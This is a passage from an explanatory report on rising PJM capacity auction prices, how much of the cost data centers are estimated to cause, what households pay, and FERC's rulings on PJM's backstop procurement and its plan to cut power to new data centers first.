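The table applies PJM's demand curve to four possible targets in a hypothetical smaller market. The top price there is $500 per megawatt per day, and plants offer a total of 102,000 MW at low prices.

| Capacity target | Offers as a share of target | Price per MW per day | Annual cost to all customers |
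|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 MW | 102 percent | $222 | $8.3 billion |
| 101,000 MW | 101 percent | $301 | $11.2 billion |
| 102,000 MW | 100 percent | $400 | $14.9 billion |
| 103,000 MW | 99 percent | $497 | $18.5 billion |

A 3 percent increase in the target more than doubles the price. If new data centers caused the whole increase, they would owe about 3 percent of the final bill, or $0.5 billion. Other customers would pay about $18 billion, up from $8.3 billion, even though their demand had not changed and the reserve had shrunk.

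In most markets, a higher price attracts more supply, which limits the price increase. PJM had very little additional supply available in July 2026, when it bought all but 77 MW of the 138,065 MW of capacity that owners offered for the full year.

### Prices and the cap

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results for the past five auctions. The reserve figures include the utilities that arrange their own capacity, and the 2024/25 target comes from PJM's planning figures for that auction.

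| Year covered | Price per MW per day | Capacity bought × price | Reserve obtained | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4 percent | 14.7 percent |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5 percent | 17.8 percent |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9 percent | 18.6 percent |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9 percent | 20.0 percent |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7 percent | 20.0 percent |

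The first price in this table was unusually low. Capacity cost $164.77 for 2018/19 and $140 for 2021/22, so today's price is about eleven times the recent low but only about twice what customers paid in those years.

The last three prices were all at the price cap. An agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set both the cap and a minimum price. The cap has stayed at about $257 per megawatt of installed capacity, but PJM converts it to accredited capacity using the rating of a gas turbine plant. That rating rose from 77 to 79 percent before the July 2026 auction, which lowered the converted cap from $333.44 to $325, so the slightly lower price doesn't mean capacity had become easier to find.

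The price cap and floor originally covered two auctions. In its *Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (2026), PJM asked FERC to extend them to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, and FERC agreed. The floor, which was $175 for 2028/29, gives plant owners some assurance of income but has not yet raised an auction price.

The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap or floor and got a price of $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. The total would have been $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual result, and the extra money would have bought only the missing 77 MW. PJM warns that owners might have made different offers without a cap, and says that a cap can discourage investment, which would cost customers money later.

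Even at the cap, PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its target, after a shortfall of about 6,500 MW in the previous auction. PJM expects to run the grid with a thinner reserve and a greater risk of having to cut supply to some customers, but the shortfall doesn't mean that there will be blackouts in 2028. PJM also plans to procure new capacity separately as a backstop.

The auction brought in only 525 MW of accredited capacity from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, even though high prices should attract them. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy told Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, that the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity". Total offers grew by 3,447 MW, mostly because PJM gave existing plants more credit and owners offered capacity they had previously left out.

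PJM has scheduled its next capacity auction, which covers 2029/30, for 9 December 2026, so no results were available as of early December. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a forecast peak load of 171,916 MW, up 3.6 percent, and a price cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day. If PJM buys the same amount of capacity as in July at that cap, the total cost will be about $17 billion.

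Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its capacity auction until it had removed data centers from its demand forecast. PJM's board refused. Advocates from five states then took the request to FERC, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM replied that uncertainty about data centers is like the other uncertainties it handles in forecasting, and its chair, Paula Conboy, said that removing data center demand could weaken reliability.

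### How much of the cost comes from data centers

The market monitor estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost without them in the demand forecast. It keeps the plant owners' offers the same and attributes the difference between the calculated cost and the actual cost to data centers.

Joseph Bowring, head of the monitoring firm, gave Utility Dive the latest result and the total for four auctions. The table also includes the monitor's earlier estimates.

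| Year covered | Total | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63 percent |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45 percent |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40 percent |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38 percent |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46 percent |

Since 2026/27 the cap has limited the actual cost, so more data center demand can't push it much higher. The estimated cost without data centers has risen from about $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion, narrowing the gap between the two. Data centers' share has therefore fallen, but this doesn't show that they are becoming less important.

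By the monitor's estimate, capacity would have become much more expensive even without data centers. That $10.1 billion, spread over the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, comes to about $200 per megawatt per day, or seven times the 2024/25 price.

Households and ordinary businesses don't pay the whole $6.3 billion either, because data centers pay capacity charges too. If data centers made up 10 percent of the demand billed for capacity, they would pay $1.6 billion of the $16.4 billion. Everyone else would pay $14.8 billion, which is $4.7 billion more than the $10.1 billion in the rerun. That increase is about three-quarters of the amount the monitor attributes to data centers. The 10 percent is only an example, but data centers' own payments also reduce what everyone else pays of the $29.4 billion.

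In the 2027/28 auction, the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost to data centers that were forecast but not yet built. This split depends on which group the monitor removes from its calculation first. Removing the unbuilt data centers eliminates most of the shortage, so removing the existing ones afterwards saves little more. If the monitor removed the existing ones first, they would probably account for more of the total.

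The $6.2 billion shows how much depends on the forecast. If a data center opens on time, its supplier pays part of the capacity bill. If it never opens, PJM still owes the plants the auction price for the capacity it bought, and the remaining customers cover the data center's share. PJM can adjust the amount of capacity in smaller follow-up auctions, but these don't reset the price in the main auction.

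The forecasts can change quickly. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after utilities lowered their estimates for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the backstop procurement could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. The original 6,800 MW matched the shortfall in the July auction. If the lower estimates are right, much of that shortage existed only in the forecast, and customers will still pay $325 for the year.

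In 2010, PJM warned that parts of New Jersey could face blackouts within two or three years. Lahvis and colleagues call the warning a false alarm, because PJM's forecast had not fully allowed for the recession. Lower demand and new transmission lines removed the problem.

### Other causes of the increase

Data centers explain the high capacity prices since 2025/26 better than they explain the sudden jump that year. PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2025/26 rose by only 2.2 percent, while the price rose more than ninefold, and several other things changed at the same time.

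The region had about 5,000 MW less generating capacity than the year before. PJM also raised its reserve target from 14.7 to 17.8 percent and changed the way it credits plants, partly because many gas plants had failed during a winter storm in December 2022. The plants and other resources in the auction got credit for about 79 percent of their installed capacity, down from about 97 percent under the old method. PJM lowered its target for credited capacity to match, so usable supply didn't fall by that much. But the market was clearly tighter, with the capacity left unsold falling from about 8,500 MW to 1,000 MW.

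The monitor's figure of $9.3 billion for that year is compatible with demand growing only 2.2 percent. The 2.2 percent measures one year's growth, while the monitor's rerun removes every data center on the grid, including those that had been running for years.

Consumer advocates blamed another rule, which at the time let some plants stay out of the auction even though customers were already paying for them. When an owner wants to close a plant, PJM sometimes pays the owner to keep it running until new power lines are ready. In *Immediate reforms needed to protect customers from next generation capacity market auction*, the advocates cite an estimate by Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's ratepayers, that including these plants would have saved customers roughly $5 billion. Utility Dive reported that advocates from Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey later asked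 FERC to order a new auction and accused PJM of failing to control suppliers' market power. PJM now enters some of these plants in the auction at $0 and credits what they earn to customers.

The $5 billion and the monitor's $9.3 billion should not be added together, because the two estimates overlap. Each describes what would have happened if one thing had been different, and either change would have relieved much of the same shortage. Their sum would explain nearly all of the $14.7 billion, leaving less than customers had paid the year before. The same caution applies to every estimate of this kind.

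Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mostly blame PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to set its reserve target and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to its version of the model.

Other experts share some of their doubts. The market monitor has argued that PJM gives too much weight to gas plant failures in past storms, because PJM now prepares for cold weather differently. PJM says it has too little evidence that the problem is solved. A consulting firm that PJM hired to review the method suggested improvements but found it generally reasonable. The $12 billion figure depends on who is right about winter risk, so it is less certain than the auction results.

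The slow arrival of new plants matters more for the later auctions. PJM's forecast peak rose by about 15,300 MW between the 2024/25 and 2028/29 auctions. Over the same period, the installed capacity available to PJM, including imports and customers who agree to cut their use, fell slightly from 202,377 MW to 202,288 MW. PJM attributes the continued growth in its forecast largely to data centers and other large loads, according to Power Magazine.

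PJM blamed the previous auction's shortfall on a "surge in data center load" combined with supply chain problems. That explanation seems to fit the later auctions too. Prices would be lower if the data centers had not come, or if developers had been able to build enough plants to serve them.

New Jersey's legislature asked the state commission in 2025 to find out whether the capacity market provides reliable supply at the lowest cost. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that it did in the past, at least for the region as a whole, but can't under present conditions. Developers struggle to get equipment and permits, and the cost of new gas plants has risen. Each auction also guarantees a price for only one year, so a company that has to recover its costs over 20 years can't rely on that price, especially when the demand forecast and market rules may change.

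The commission had made a similar objection when PJM designed the market in 2006. New Jersey then tried to give developers 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity. Federal courts struck down the program because it interfered with wholesale prices, which FERC regulates. In 2016, the Supreme Court rejected a similar program in Maryland.

Lahvis and colleagues call data centers the main cause of the current risk to supply and recommend that reforms assign data centers the costs and risks of serving them. They also warn that longer contracts could shift a risk from plant owners to existing ratepayers.

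### What a household pays

PJM says that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers. Some suppliers own power plants or bought capacity earlier at a fixed price. Higher prices therefore have less effect in states such as Virginia and West Virginia, where utilities own plants.

Customers in New Jersey have much less protection. Lahvis and colleagues say that suppliers there buy all or nearly all of their capacity through the auctions, and that retail customers are "directly and fully exposed" to the results. Contracts with suppliers can delay an increase, but only until the next contract.

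At a capacity price of $325 per megawatt per day, an exposed household that uses 2.5 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks pays about 81 cents a day for capacity, or $25 a month. At $28.92, it paid about $2 a month, so the increase is roughly $23 a month.

If the monitor's 38 percent applies evenly, data centers account for about $9.50 of the $25. Without them, the price would be about $200 and the household would pay the other $15.50. A household that used 5 kilowatts at the peak, perhaps because of electric heating or a large air conditioner, would pay twice as much in each case.

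The Natural Resources Defense Council, cited by AlSammarraie, estimates a much larger increase of $70 a month by 2028. The table shows the kind of assumptions that would produce this figure if the whole increase came from capacity charges. It gives the monthly increase since 2024/25 for three households, at the actual price and at the two prices from PJM's rerun without a cap.

| Household use at the peak | $325 (actual) | $554.72 (no cap, most of PJM) | $776.69 (no cap, northern Illinois) |
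|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kW | $23 | $40 | $57 |
| 4 kW | $36 | $64 | $91 |
| 5 kW | $45 | $80 | $114 |

With the cap in place, a household would need to use nearly 8 kilowatts at the peak to pay an extra $70. Without it, about 4.4 kilowatts would be enough in most of the region. The $70 estimate is plausible for a household with fairly high use if it was based on the cap expiring after 2027/28, as originally agreed. FERC has since extended the cap to cover 2028/29. The estimate would also have to include causes other than data centers, unless it was based on a much larger price effect from them than the monitor has found.

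A better estimate of the 2028/29 increase in capacity charges for a typical exposed household is $23 a month, with about $10 of that due to data centers. Higher energy prices and the cost of new power lines would add to both amounts.

### What existing reactors earn

The auction pays the same price to a new gas plant and to a reactor that opened in the 1970s. Nuclear plants provided 30,678 MW of accredited capacity for 2028/29, including some that utilities committed outside the auction. At $325 per MW-day, that capacity is worth about $3.6 billion a year, compared with $0.3 billion at the 2024/25 price.

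For a plant the size of Calvert Cliffs (1,790 MW), the annual value of capacity rises from about $18 million to $202 million, assuming a capacity credit of 95 percent. This adds about $13 per megawatt-hour to the plant's earnings, with no change in its output. If the owner has already sold the capacity at a lower fixed price, the buyer gets the benefit.

The extra revenue strengthens Constellation's position when it negotiates with technology companies. A company that wants a reactor's capacity has to offer at least what the owner expects to earn at auction, and data centers have helped raise that amount.

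At the same 95 percent credit, the uprates in the Google and Amazon deals would add about 1,030 MW of accredited capacity, or about 15 percent of the July 2026 shortfall. The added capacity would make the grid more reliable but would not have lowered the price in that auction. If $554.72 was the top of the uncapped demand curve, as the shortage suggests, PJM would have needed more than 8,000 MW of extra capacity to bring the price below the $325 cap.

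Likewise, while the price is at the cap, another Google data center makes the shortage worse but can't raise the capacity price. The present cap ends with the 2029/30 auction, before most of the uprates are due. In a later auction without a cap, another 1,000 MW of demand could raise the price for everyone, and 1,000 MW of uprates could help lower it.

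## PJM's plans to charge new data centers, and the federal rulings on them

On 16 January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. They wanted PJM to charge the cost to data centers that neither bring their own new supply nor agree to lose power when the grid runs short. In their statement, quoted in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000*, they also called for reforming the capacity market to "prevent consumers from bearing excessive ongoing costs".

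The statement had no legal force, but PJM's board published a similar plan the same day. Laura Swett, FERC's chair, said the two plans had a lot in common, including a backstop auction and better demand forecasts, Utility Dive reported.

PJM's board turned these ideas into two proposals. One, a backstop procurement, would buy new capacity and charge the areas where data centers are growing. The other would have cut power first to new data centers that lacked matching new supply. FERC provisionally accepted the backstop on 29 September and rejected most of the other proposal on 9 October.

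### How the backstop would buy capacity

PJM filed the backstop proposal on 31 July 2026 for a one-time purchase to fill the 6,831 MW gap left by that month's capacity auction. Under PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), data centers and developers of new plants can first sign contracts with each other, with help from a matchmaking service that PJM started in June. PJM would then buy any capacity still missing.

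PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement*, the board decision behind the filing, gives the detailed terms. PJM would offer new plants a capacity price for up to 15 years, from June 2028 to May 2043. The end date is fixed, so a plant that starts in June 2031 would get only 12 years. New batteries and customers who commit to using less power at peak times could also take part.

Each seller PJM chose would receive the price it offered, unlike in the ordinary auction. PJM would choose plants with the earliest start dates first and, among those with the same date, the cheapest first. The average price across all the chosen plants could not exceed $555 per megawatt per day, but a single plant could charge more. For example, if PJM bought 300 MW at $500 and 100 MW at $700, the average would be $550.

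When PJM reran the July auction without a cap, the price for most of the region matched the backstop's limit, but the backstop would pay that price only to new plants. Developers may stay out of ordinary auctions if they expect another backstop later, although PJM says it will hold only one.

PJM would pay for the capacity through a contract for differences, which works like the financial PPA described earlier. Each plant would have to offer its capacity at $0 in the ordinary auctions, so that PJM is almost certain to accept the offer. The backstop would then make up the difference between the auction price and the promised price.

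If a plant with 100 MW of accredited capacity was promised $500 per megawatt per day and the auction clears at $325, the plant is short by $175 per megawatt per day. That comes to about $6.4 million a year.

| Auction price per MW per day | Plant earns in the auction | Backstop payment |
|---|---|---|
| $29 | $1.1 million a year | $17.2 million a year |
| $175 | $6.4 million a year | $11.9 million a year |
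| $325 | $11.9 million a year | $6.4 million a year |
| $500 | $18.3 million a year | nothing |
| $555 | $20.3 million a year | plant pays back $2.0 million a year |

The last row assumes that payments under the contract can go either way, as they usually can in contracts for differences. PJM's *DRAFT Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) has a section on allocating credits as well as charges, which suggests that they can here too.

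The backstop costs the most when capacity is plentiful. If many of the expected data centers never opened, the auction price would probably fall, and whoever had to pay for the backstop would owe more. The first row uses the auction price for 2024/25, when PJM had spare capacity.

The plants' owners would also carry some risks. If PJM later decided that the plant in this example provided only 90 MW of dependable capacity, it would pay for only 90 MW. The owner of a late plant would owe 20 percent of the promised price, or about $3.7 million a year in this example, unless unfinished grid work was the only cause of the delay. PJM would cancel the deal after three years of delay. Developers would have to post collateral equal to three years of these charges when they bid, and include the cost of any network upgrades in their offers.

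### Who would pay for it

The backstop would charge data centers only for the difference between the promised price and the auction price. In the example at $325, the new plant costs $18.3 million a year. Data centers might pay the $6.4 million difference, but the other $11.9 million would go into the ordinary capacity charge, which households help pay. So even if the plan worked perfectly, data centers would not pay the full cost of the new plants. The plan also would not refund the extra amount other customers already pay because data centers have raised the auction price.

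PJM planned to divide the backstop's cost in two steps:

- Each zone, roughly the area of one utility, would get a share based on how much its demand was forecast to grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028. That share would stay the same for all 15 years.
- The local utility would tell PJM which customers were responsible, and PJM would bill their load-serving entities.

If the utility did not assign the cost, PJM would spread it across everyone in the zone according to their existing shares of peak demand. PJM acknowledged that without state rules for charging data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

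The next table shows how much this fallback could matter. It assumes a zone with a peak demand of 12,000 MW, including 1,000 MW from new data centers. The zone is responsible for 1,000 MW of new capacity, and the difference to be paid is $175 per MW-day, or $63.9 million a year.

| | Utility assigns the cost to new data centers | PJM spreads it over the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with a peak of 300 MW | $19.2 million a year | $1.6 million a year |
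| Household responsible for 2.5 kW of the peak | nothing | $13 a year |
| Share paid by customers other than new data centers | nothing | 92 percent |

The data center saves more than $17 million a year, while each household pays about $1 a month. Data centers have also raised the capacity price, which is likely to cost an exposed household far more, roughly $10 a month. If PJM bought all 6,831 MW at an average of $555 per MW-day while the auction price stayed at $325, the difference would be about $570 million a year across the region. That is much less than the $6.3 billion of the 2028/29 capacity cost that the market monitor attributes to data centers. But the backstop lasts longer, and over 15 years the difference would total about $8.6 billion.

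Households could also benefit from the new plants. Filling the whole gap would not have lowered July's capped price, but in a similar auction without a cap, it would lower the price from $555 to about $444, based on PJM's demand curve. That would save the household in the table around $8 a month, more than its $1 share of the backstop. The saving would disappear if demand kept growing as fast as supply. Howland reports that PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70,000 MW by 2038, about ten times the size of the original purchase.

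The main problem for utilities and retail suppliers was the 15-year commitment. If a utility forecast 1,000 MW of new data centers and only 600 MW arrived, its zone would keep the original share of the cost. If a supplier went bankrupt, PJM would divide its unpaid charges among the other suppliers paying for the backstop.

PJM also wanted load-serving entities to post $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt they were responsible for. A supplier serving a 300 MW data center could have needed $450 million. That is more than the data center's 15-year bill for the backstop, which would be about $380 million if the backstop's average price was $555 per megawatt-day and the auction price stayed at $325. The collateral would protect other customers from a default, but it could make it hard for smaller suppliers to serve data centers.

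### FERC's September ruling

FERC has to decide whether new market rules are "just and reasonable" and whether they discriminate unfairly. If it has doubts, it can accept a proposal but suspend it for up to five months while it investigates. FERC did this with the backstop on 29 September.

Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's summary of the commission's decisions, lists the parts that FERC wanted to examine further:

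- how PJM divided the cost among customers
- how much collateral load-serving entities had to post
- what a transmission owner, usually a utility, would owe if it left PJM during the 15 years

Under the board's exit terms, a utility responsible for 500 MW at $500 per megawatt-day with ten years remaining would have had to pay about $913 million before leaving PJM. Without such a rule, a utility could let PJM order new plants for its data centers and then leave, and the remaining members would have to pay for the plants.

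FERC planned to settle these questions through a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing. It also opened a separate proceeding so it could order changes if necessary. But it encouraged PJM to save time by filing a better version.

PJM says FERC "largely accepted" its proposal. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, calls the decision a partial approval and says the commission focused on cost allocation. Both descriptions are defensible, since FERC kept the basic design of the purchase but did not settle who would pay for it, which was the most important part for households.

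The ruling came one day before PJM had planned to start taking bids. PJM postponed the purchase, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess". Under the original schedule, PJM would have chosen the new plants by 2 December, a week before its next capacity auction.

On 9 October 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had filed a statement with FERC backing changes to the cost allocation (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*). The department wants data centers to pay for the plants and grid equipment they need, and PJM to use accurate and transparent information about demand. It also says that data centers should be able to "build, bring, or buy" their capacity.

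The department says this kind of procurement would lower electricity costs. It could, if it added enough new plants to reduce auction prices. But charging data centers for the backstop would mostly keep a new cost off household bills, rather than reduce the costs already on them.

### The revised plan and the smaller shortage

PJM filed its revised plan on 29 October. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM now bases the charges on the growth of large loads, measured from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/29 forecast. Utilities must report how much of this growth is firm. The earlier version used forecasts for both years and counted demand growth more generally.

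The revised plan lowers the collateral requirement and would keep load-serving entities that leave PJM responsible for their charges until the end of the term. PJM also removed an exemption that would have let some municipal and cooperative utilities opt out. It kept the 15-year limit and the $555 average.

The new formula should shift more of the cost to suppliers that serve data centers. But some suppliers serve both a data center and thousands of households, and states still decide how to divide the cost between these customers. PJM did not say in its announcement whether it would keep the fallback that charges everyone in a zone.

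The purchase may now be much smaller; Jefferies analysts suggested 630 MW. If lower forecasts explain the whole drop, utilities have removed about 6,600 MW of expected peak demand, or 4 percent of the forecast PJM used in July.

One possible explanation for such a large change is that utilities removed projects that were never likely to be built, including some that developers had proposed in several places at once. In that case, the original plan would have bought far too much capacity. At $555 per MW-day, buying 6,831 MW instead of 630 MW would add about $520 million a year in costs above the auction price, if that price stays at $325.

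Utilities also have a new reason to report less demand, because each firm megawatt can now bring a share of the backstop's cost. Some planned data centers may not yet have signed the agreements needed to count as firm. If PJM leaves them out and they open anyway, the region will be short of capacity again. The consulting firm ICF thinks the revised plan reduces the risk to utilities, as Howland reports, but the plan may not reduce the risk of a shortage.

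As of early December 2026, FERC had not ruled on PJM's revised plan, and PJM had not bought any capacity through the backstop or charged any data center for it. FERC normally has 60 days to decide on a filing of this kind, which would put its deadline in late December. If it approves the plan, PJM will take bids from 1 to 28 March 2027, set the final amount on 28 April and announce the results on 10 May. Any plants chosen in May will come too late for the capacity auction on 9 December 2026.

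### The plan to cut power to new data centers first

When the grid does not have enough power, PJM can order utilities to disconnect customers. Utilities usually rotate these outages among neighborhoods. Under PJM's second plan, new data centers without matching new supply would have lost power first.

If PJM were 800 MW short on a hot evening and 2,000 MW of new data centers had no matching supply, the plan would require those data centers to cut their use by 800 MW before anyone else lost power. They might run their own generators or move some of their computing to another region. A data center that had paid for enough new capacity would have the same protection as other customers.

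PJM's plan included an "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" for data centers without supply and "Bring Your Own New Capacity" rules for those with it. The plan would have given companies a strong reason to pay for new plants without requiring them to.

FERC rejected both parts on 9 October. It found that some provisions appeared to be outside its authority and that PJM had not shown the others to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination, according to the Troutman Energy Report. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) links both objections to the cuts, which FERC said intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory.

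The objection about state authority is that deciding which customers lose power first looks a lot like setting the terms of retail service, which the states regulate, not FERC. PJM could argue that it already orders power cuts to protect the wider grid, but it normally tells a utility how much to cut and does not choose the customers.

The discrimination objection would apply if, for example, a new data center and an old steel mill each used 300 MW on an evening when power ran short. Turning off either one would help the grid equally, yet the plan would cut off the data center and protect the mill. PJM's best reply is that the grid already had plants to serve the mill, while the new data center created the need for more. FERC's wording allows PJM to return with better evidence on this point, but a rule that FERC has no authority to approve would be harder to fix.

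Data center companies had made similar objections in 2025, when PJM first suggested connecting some large customers without buying capacity for them. They argued that the proposal would single them out. They generally prefer to sign contracts for new supply voluntarily, as Google and Amazon have done.

The market monitor wanted PJM to go further, arguing that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it could not serve reliably. On 23 March 2026, FERC rejected the monitor's complaint, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unreasonable without that authority. RTO Insider reports that reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to solve it. FERC added that its decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" the monitor raised.

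State consumer advocates joined the monitor in asking PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. Removing them would protect households from both the price increase and the cost of the backstop. But the data centers might open anyway, leaving PJM with too little capacity for everyone. Removing them would work much better if PJM could also delay connecting them or cut their power first in a shortage, but FERC has not approved either.

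FERC did accept PJM's definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of these customers. GridBeyond's *PJM Board directs FERC filing on Reliability Backstop Procurement* says utilities will have to give PJM the information it needs to improve its forecasts. The registry could help PJM spot projects that appear in more than one forecast, though it will not itself make data centers pay for anything. PJM needs reliable figures for data center growth to divide the backstop's costs fairly.

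FERC rejected most of the plan, as AlSammarraie correctly writes, but the plan would not have forced large new users to bring their own generation. They could have connected without it by agreeing to have their power cut first. He is also right that Google's decision to pay for new nuclear capacity remains voluntary. However, data centers may have to pay for PJM's backstop procurement, because FERC has accepted the basic idea and PJM wants them to bear the cost.

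States can still make power cuts a condition of retail service, and data centers can agree to them. The idea of data centers bringing their own capacity came up again in November, when grid operators responded to a separate FERC inquiry into how large loads connect, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

### How the Google and Amazon uprates would count

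The 3,200 MW of existing output in the two deals would not count as new supply under the backstop, though the 1,080 MW of uprates might. The board's terms do not mention uprates, but they allow resources that add new generating capacity, have new rights to deliver it to the grid, and start operating it by 1 June 2032.

That date could exclude the last uprates in both deals, since Constellation's schedule for each deal runs into 2032. An uprate planned for 2028 might fail a different test if Constellation has already committed the uprate's capacity in an ordinary auction.

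If the uprates qualified, PJM could treat the Google and Amazon agreements as signed contracts for new supply and buy that much less capacity through the backstop. The uprates would provide about 1,030 MW of accredited capacity, so counting all of them would reduce the original target from 6,831 MW to about 5,800 MW. They would more than cover a target of 630 MW, unless the analysts had already subtracted the two deals to get that figure. But most of the uprates will arrive after 2028/29, the year of the shortage that the backstop is supposed to fill, so PJM could meet its target on paper and still be short of power that year.

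It is less clear whether Google and Amazon would get credit for this on their own bills. The board's terms reduce how much PJM buys but let local utilities decide which customers pay for the rest. A utility in Virginia might charge a Google data center for the backstop even though Google is already paying for uprates in Illinois. Google could reasonably argue that it was paying twice.

Constellation might instead sell the uprates' capacity to PJM through the backstop, but only if it kept that capacity. The companies have not disclosed whether it did. At a promised price of $500 and an auction price of $325, the backstop would pay Constellation about $54 million a year for the Google uprates' capacity. Other data centers would pay most of that if utilities assigned the cost to them, and households would pay most of it under the fallback. Other customers would then bear some of the upgrade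 costs, contrary to Google's promise. There is no sign that Constellation plans to do this, but the public terms do not rule it out.

Under the plan that FERC rejected, the uprates would presumably have protected Google's and Amazon's data centers from being cut off first, but only once the new capacity was running. If the companies opened data centers faster than the uprates arrived, they would have had to find other new capacity in the meantime or accept the risk of power cuts. Without the plan, everyone on the grid shares that risk.

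## Who pays for connections and new transmission lines

To connect a new data center, the local utility has to build a substation and a short line to the site. If the extra demand would overload nearby lines, the utility also has to reinforce the shared grid, which is called a network upgrade. If many data centers come to one area, PJM may plan large regional lines to bring in power from elsewhere.

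| | Who pays first | How the cost reaches other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and line for one data center | The data center or the utility, depending on the utility's rules | If the utility pays, it can add the cost to the transmission charge for its whole zone |
| Network upgrades nearby | Usually the utility | Through the zone's transmission charge |
| Regional lines | The company that builds them | PJM divides the cost among zones, and each zone's customers pay its share |

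### How a zone divides the cost

A zone's customers share its transmission costs in proportion to their peak demand. Each utility updates those costs every year with a FERC-approved formula, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, sent to PJM on 18 June 2026. The utility can therefore add a new line to its charges without a new rate case.

Allocating costs by peak demand favors customers whose demand is steady. At $50,000 per megawatt a year, a household responsible for 2.5 kilowatts of the peak pays $125 a year. If it uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month, that is 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that runs at the same level all year pays about 0.6 cents, less than half as much. The usual justification is that utilities have to build the grid to meet peak demand. But a data center that switches to its own generators during the peak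 hour can avoid much of the charge, and other customers in the zone pay the difference.

The earlier example of a zone with a $500 million network and a peak of 10,000 MW can also show when a data center covers the costs it adds. Here, a data center asks for 500 MW, and the utility builds a line for it. The table assumes that customers pay 12 percent of the line's construction cost each year, which covers investors' returns, taxes, maintenance and gradual repayment. The household again uses 2.5 kilowatts at the peak.

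| Cost of the line | Demand that arrives | Charge per MW | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 500 MW | $49,300 | $24.7 million | $6.7 million less | $1.70 lower |
| $400 million | 500 MW | $52,200 | $26.1 million | $21.9 million more | $5.50 higher |
| $400 million | 250 MW | $53,500 | $13.4 million | $34.6 million more | $8.70 higher |
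| $400 million | none | $54,800 | nothing | $48.0 million more | $12.00 higher |

The $150 million line adds $18 million a year to the zone's costs, and the data center pays more than that, so other customers in the zone save a little. The $400 million line adds $48 million a year, and the data center's payments cover only a little over half of that, even if it arrives on time and uses all the power it asked for.

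### Connections and local upgrades

A company that builds a power plant in PJM must pay for all the network upgrades its plant requires. The same rule applies to a customer that requests new transmission service. A data center that buys power through the local utility is usually treated differently, because the utility already has transmission service. The utility can notify PJM of the extra demand and plan the local work itself. PJM checks only that the work won't harm the wider grid, and the cost is charged to the utility's zone.

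A 2025 report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, found that customers in seven PJM states were already paying for transmission work that data centers needed, according to Energy Central. The group identified which of the local projects that utilities had submitted to PJM connected data centers. It put the cost of the 2024 projects at about $4.3 billion.

That figure is the construction cost, which customers repay over decades. At 12 percent, they pay about $520 million a year. Data centers cover part of that through their own transmission charges, so other customers pay less than the full amount. The study shows that utilities spread connection costs over everyone in a zone, but not how much each household loses, if anything.

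Some utilities have started asking data centers to guarantee a minimum payment toward the transmission network. ComEd in Illinois, PECO in Pennsylvania and AES Ohio have all filed agreements of this kind with FERC, each with a large customer. In an agreement with Amazon, AES Ohio committed to subtracting these payments from the costs it collects from other customers. AES Ohio expects more than 6,300 MW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand, so its existing customers could face large costs if the data centers don't come.

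### Regional lines

PJM spreads half the cost of the largest lines across all its zones according to their shares of peak demand, and the other half according to each zone's expected use of the line. According to PJM's *FERC Order on Docket Nos. EL15-18-005, et al* (2026), this split applies to lines of 500 kilovolts or more and to double-circuit 345-kilovolt lines. PJM generally assigns the cost of smaller reliability projects by use alone.

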